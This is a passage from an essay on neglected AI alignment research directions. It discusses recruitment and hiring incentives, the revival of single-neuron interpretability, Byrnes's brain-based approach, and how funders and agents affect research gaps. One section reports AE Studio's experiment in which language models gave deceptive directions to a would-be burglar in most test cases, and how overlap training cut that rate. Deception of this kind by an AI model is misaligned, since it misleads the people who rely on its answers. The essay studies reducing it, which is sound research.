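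Aschenbrenner also made an argument that helps the theorists he criticised. He said that the effort spent on alignment so far wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so the failure to solve alignment was almost no evidence that it couldn't be solved. Likewise, if only a handful of people have tried a direction without success, that is almost no evidence that it can't work.

### How other researchers replied

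Wentworth's essay drew a long argument in the comments, where the recruitment claim held up poorly. A commenter from MATS, a fellowship that pairs newcomers with experienced mentors, wrote that only about 20% of its fellows in the last four rounds had been undergraduates, while about half were working professionals. Student groups ranked below personal recommendations, social media, online courses and two other sources as a route to applying. MATS is only one programme, and its fellows may have encountered alignment through a student group years earlier, but Wentworth gave no figures.

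Several people defended the drunk who looks for his keys under the streetlight. Suppose there is a 10% chance that he dropped them there, where a search would find them 80% of the time, and a 90% chance that he dropped them in the park, where a search would find them 5% of the time. He has an 8% chance of finding them under the light and a 4.5% chance in the park, so he is right to search under the light. But if a hundred people are already searching there, one more will add very little and should probably try the park.

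Others argued that theorists get too little feedback. Experimenters often learn within weeks that an idea is wrong, while a theorist can spend years on mathematics that turns out to be irrelevant to real AI systems. One commenter thought the field's biggest mistake was waiting so long to experiment on actual models. Another objected that nobody has a superintelligent system to experiment on, so anyone who wants to predict how one will behave soon has to rely on theory.

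Theorists also disagree about which parts of the problem are hard. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, listed 27 points on which he differed from Yudkowsky. A commenter argued that, given such disagreement, most people's view of the problem must be wrong, so researchers who refuse to be distracted may spend years on something irrelevant. The commenter guessed that this stubbornness had done about as much harm as streetlighting.

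A reader who had followed language models replied that many language researchers used to see larger neural networks as a distraction, because they thought the networks picked up only the surface of language and scaling them up wouldn't bring real understanding any closer. Larger networks turned out to be the way forward, and the reader suggested that the work on today's models that Wentworth dismisses might too. Wentworth answered that such work should be judged by whether its results will still apply once everything else about the system has changed. He made an exception for interpretability, which he thought might handle the core problems if the field had about ten times as long as it seems to have.

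In the reply most useful to a newcomer, a commenter whom the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) had once supported explained why so few people work on theory. MIRI developed the agent foundations agenda, and when it more or less declared defeat, many people decided that any similar approach was hopeless. The commenter disagreed, saying that MIRI had done important work but had also been something of an echo chamber, had paid too little attention to earlier research and had been badly organised.

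If that is fair, MIRI made a real attempt, but only one. Suppose a team with those faults would fail 70% of the time on a good direction and 95% of the time on a bad one. Its failure then cuts the odds that the direction is good by only about a quarter. If 20 other people left because MIRI had given up, their departures add almost no further evidence.

### Who gets hired

Hiring is better evidence for Wentworth's view of incentives than undergraduate recruitment. In late 2025 MATS Research interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in AI safety. Organisations doing technical research strongly preferred what MATS calls iterators, people who can quickly run experiments on an established agenda. They had less demand for connectors, who create new agendas. The report's author explained in a comment that most organisations start with one connector and hire everyone else to carry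 out the founder's ideas.

Organisations have too few senior people to supervise juniors, so a bad hire does serious damage. They therefore rely more on recommendations from researchers they trust than on interviews or even publications. A newcomer who spends a year working alone in an empty direction may have nobody to vouch for the work, whereas a year extending a well-known researcher's agenda would provide a referee whom every employer recognises.

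Short grants have a similar effect. One young researcher commented on Wentworth's essay that almost all junior researchers are pushed to keep producing papers for longer than they should, and that he would have stopped sooner if his grants hadn't required visible progress. Another described trying to work on the hard problems several times, for months at a time, alone and without funding, and burning out each time.

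Employers may soon value connectors more. Most of the technical organisations MATS interviewed expected this to happen within two years, as AI takes over more of the routine experiments. But MATS describes its report as a summary of impressions, and it hadn't formally checked how well its previous report, from 2024, had held up.

The charge is fair about incentives, so the small number of people working on a theoretical direction is weaker evidence against that direction. But somebody still has to show that the direction is good, and the history of particular directions is a better guide to whether it is than the general argument.

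### Single neurons, abandoned and reopened

The first people who tried to interpret neural networks looked at individual neurons. Some seemed to stand for recognisable things, but others didn't. One famous neuron in an image-recognition network responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same neurons. If that is right, studying a single neuron reveals very little, and researchers have to separate the concepts before they can study the network.

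Nick Cammarata helped create this view and now disputes it. In 2019 he and Chris Olah, a pioneer of interpretability, found a car detector whose signal seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, and they published it as an example of superposition. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), Cammarata says they misread the circuit, and that it was the only one of its kind they showed and the only one he ever saw.

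However, much of the field had better reasons than that one example for turning to sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into simpler features. In 2023 Anthropic rated the neurons of a small language model on a 14-point scale, and the median neuron scored zero, meaning that the rater couldn't guess what it did. The same year, researchers on an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could make sense of only about 1.7% of neurons by their most generous measure.

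Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, pointed out that replacing one layer's activity with a leading autoencoder's reconstruction of it usually made the model predict text about as badly as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. The next year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team made work on autoencoders a lower priority.

A few researchers had kept studying neurons throughout. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, a paper for ICML 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues found that researchers can describe a computation inside a model with about as few neurons as autoencoder features.

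Cammarata's essay then drew wide attention to the subject. He estimates that about 90% of neurons in the open language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, counting each neuron's positive and negative signals separately. Another 7% have two related jobs, and he doesn't yet understand the remaining 2% to 4%. He warns that the figures depend on where you draw the line between one job and two.

He also retrained the old image-recognition network with ordinary design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer made sense, but 99% to 100% did in the new version. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks even the cat-and-car neuron responded to something simple, a V shape that cats and cars share.

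More systematic tests followed within weeks. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, who work with Cammarata at the company Goodfire, switched off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the specialised parts of another Qwen model (*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, 2026). The model's loss rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write a short description of what each neuron responds to. Using the description, a second model could tell a passage that activates the neuron from random text 95% of the time. This is a fairly easy test, because most random text has nothing to do with the neuron's subject.

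Shone and Dunlap (2026) at Anthropic studied both what makes neurons fire and what they add to a model's output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. One neuron fires on text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, a password-cracking tool and the fourth Gospel, but adds the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

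Neurons also have some practical use. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) reports that they were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples, but steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. They also helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model.

Other researchers think the excitement has gone too far. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the big picture.

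Model size may also be a problem. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) tested 23 open models and measured how many neurons each needed to keep its loss from rising by more than 2.9%. The smallest model in Google's Gemma 3 family needed 37.9% of its neurons for each token, and the largest needed 21.5%. But because the largest has many more neurons, it needed about 20 times as many. Following that many neurons at once could be very hard, even if each has a clear function.

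Avoiding this direction in 2023 was reasonable, because two laboratories had measured neurons and published discouraging results. By 2025, those results were two years old, the tools and models had improved, and the main alternative had run into problems. People who declined to work on the direction in 2025 were mostly repeating a judgement from 2023, much as computer-vision researchers in 2010 repeated one from the 1990s. The direction also belonged to interpretability, the most crowded part of the field, so a newcomer who looked only at the number of people in each area would not have noticed the gap.

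### A neglected idea that somebody tested

AE Studio, the company that looks for overlooked alignment ideas, began promoting self-other overlap as a neglected approach in 2024. The idea comes from research on empathy, which found that some of the same brain activity occurs when people feel pain and when they see others in pain. AE Studio trained language models to process statements about themselves and statements about others with more similar internal activity. It hoped this would make the models less likely to deceive people.

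In the main test, each model had to direct a would-be burglar to one of two rooms. AE Studio counted the answer as deceptive if the model sent him to the room with the cheap object. In results from December 2024, deceptive answers dropped sharply in all three models.

| Model | Deceptive answers before | Deceptive answers after |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral, 7 billion parameters | 73.6% | 17.2% |
| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 100% | 9.3% |
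| CalmeRys, 78 billion | 100% | 2.7% |

The models lost little or none of their general ability. But the training may only have taught them to answer a question about the burglar as if it were about themselves. A model that confuses the two would give truthful directions without being more honest, and it might also be worse at helping people who know less than it does. Such a simple scenario is weak evidence of how a capable system with a strong reason to lie would behave.

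Still, AE Studio produced a result that other people can check, where before there was only an argument about whether the idea sounded promising. All three models are free to download, so a sceptic could repeat the experiment on harder cases in a few weeks. Poor results would be a much better reason to reject the direction than the fact that nobody had tried it.

### One man and the hypothalamus

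Steven Byrnes's research direction has stayed small for years. He studies what it would take to align an AI system that learned the way a human brain does. In a 2022 series of posts, he divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch and a smaller part, including the hypothalamus and brainstem, that supplies inborn drives such as hunger and the wish for other people's approval. If engineers build a system like the first part, they will have to decide what to put in place of the second. Byrnes therefore wants to know how the brain produces compassion and other social feelings, and in 2024 he published a first sketch of how it might do so.

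He works on this because he expects language models to fall short of human-level general intelligence and thinks a different, more brain-like kind of system will reach it. Most alignment researchers study language models, and most neuroscientists don't study alignment, so very few people have both the knowledge and the motive to join him.

The disagreement here is mostly about what kind of AI will be built. Someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that powerful AI will resemble the brain should value the direction eight times as highly as someone who puts the chance at 10%, even if they agree about the quality of Byrnes's work. The progress of language models since 2022 has made his premise less likely, but it hasn't shown that he is wrong about the brain, and if the premise is true, almost nobody else will have prepared for it. The small number of people working on this direction mainly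 reflects a forecast that powerful AI won't resemble the brain, rather than an oversight or a judgment about the quality of the research. A newcomer should decide whether they share that forecast before reading any neuroscience.

### Do funders and AI agents close gaps faster?

Funders now advertise for work they think is missing. In February 2025 Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in 21 areas. Most were experimental, such as testing how models hide their reasoning, but the list also included theoretical work and new "moonshots" for aligning superintelligence. A call like this can quickly fill a gap the funder has noticed, but it does less for an idea nobody at the funder has had, unless one of the categories is broad enough to include it.

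Grant length may matter as much as the list of topics. The commenter from MATS agreed that young researchers shouldn't have to work towards a new application every six months, and hoped to find money for some fellows to explore unusual directions for a year or two. That would give someone like Alice more than a few months to find out whether she was really stuck.

AI agents have already greatly reduced the work needed to try some directions. Qwen3-32B has around 1.6 million neurons, and a person who spent ten minutes on each would need more than 130 working years to describe them all. For a long time, researchers could practically only study a few neurons or look for a shortcut. Goodfire's agents can run experiments on neurons and write the descriptions, and Shone and Dunlap used a Claude agent to help choose neurons for their safety tests. The work also drew attention quickly. In November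 2026, The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reported that OpenAI had been discussing acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

But people chose this direction, and agents did the repetitive part. The organisations that MATS interviewed expect a similar division of labour elsewhere. Within two to five years, they expect to need fewer juniors for technical work and to value research taste more, including the ability to spot promising directions. If they are right, agents will do more to speed up work on gaps that somebody has already noticed than to help anyone notice new ones.

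Mathematics provides some evidence the other way. The AI-generated solution to a Millennium problem in September 2026 required ideas that generations of mathematicians had failed to find. But a model can try thousands of approaches to a proof and keep the one that works, because mathematicians can check it, while nobody can check in the same way whether a research direction will matter in five years. Agents will therefore probably fill gaps fastest where they can quickly test whether an idea works, which is where researchers already fill them fastest.

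AI agents may also give established people an advantage. The organisations that MATS interviewed found that senior engineers got far more out of AI tools than juniors did, because the seniors could tell when the AI's code was badly designed. Senior researchers are often the ones who have thought of a neglected direction but had no time to pursue it. If an agent can run a first experiment overnight, many of these researchers may try it.

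That would make their absence stronger evidence against a direction. In the earlier worked example, five refusals lowered the chance that a direction was good from 10% to about 4%. If quick experiments made an informed person 50% likely to take up a good direction instead of 20%, and 5% likely to take up a bad one instead of 2%, five refusals would lower that chance to less than 0.5%. This applies only to refusals by people who could have used the agents. If five people turned down a direction in 2023, when the first experiment would have taken each of them six months, their refusals don't count more heavily against it now that the same experiment takes a night.
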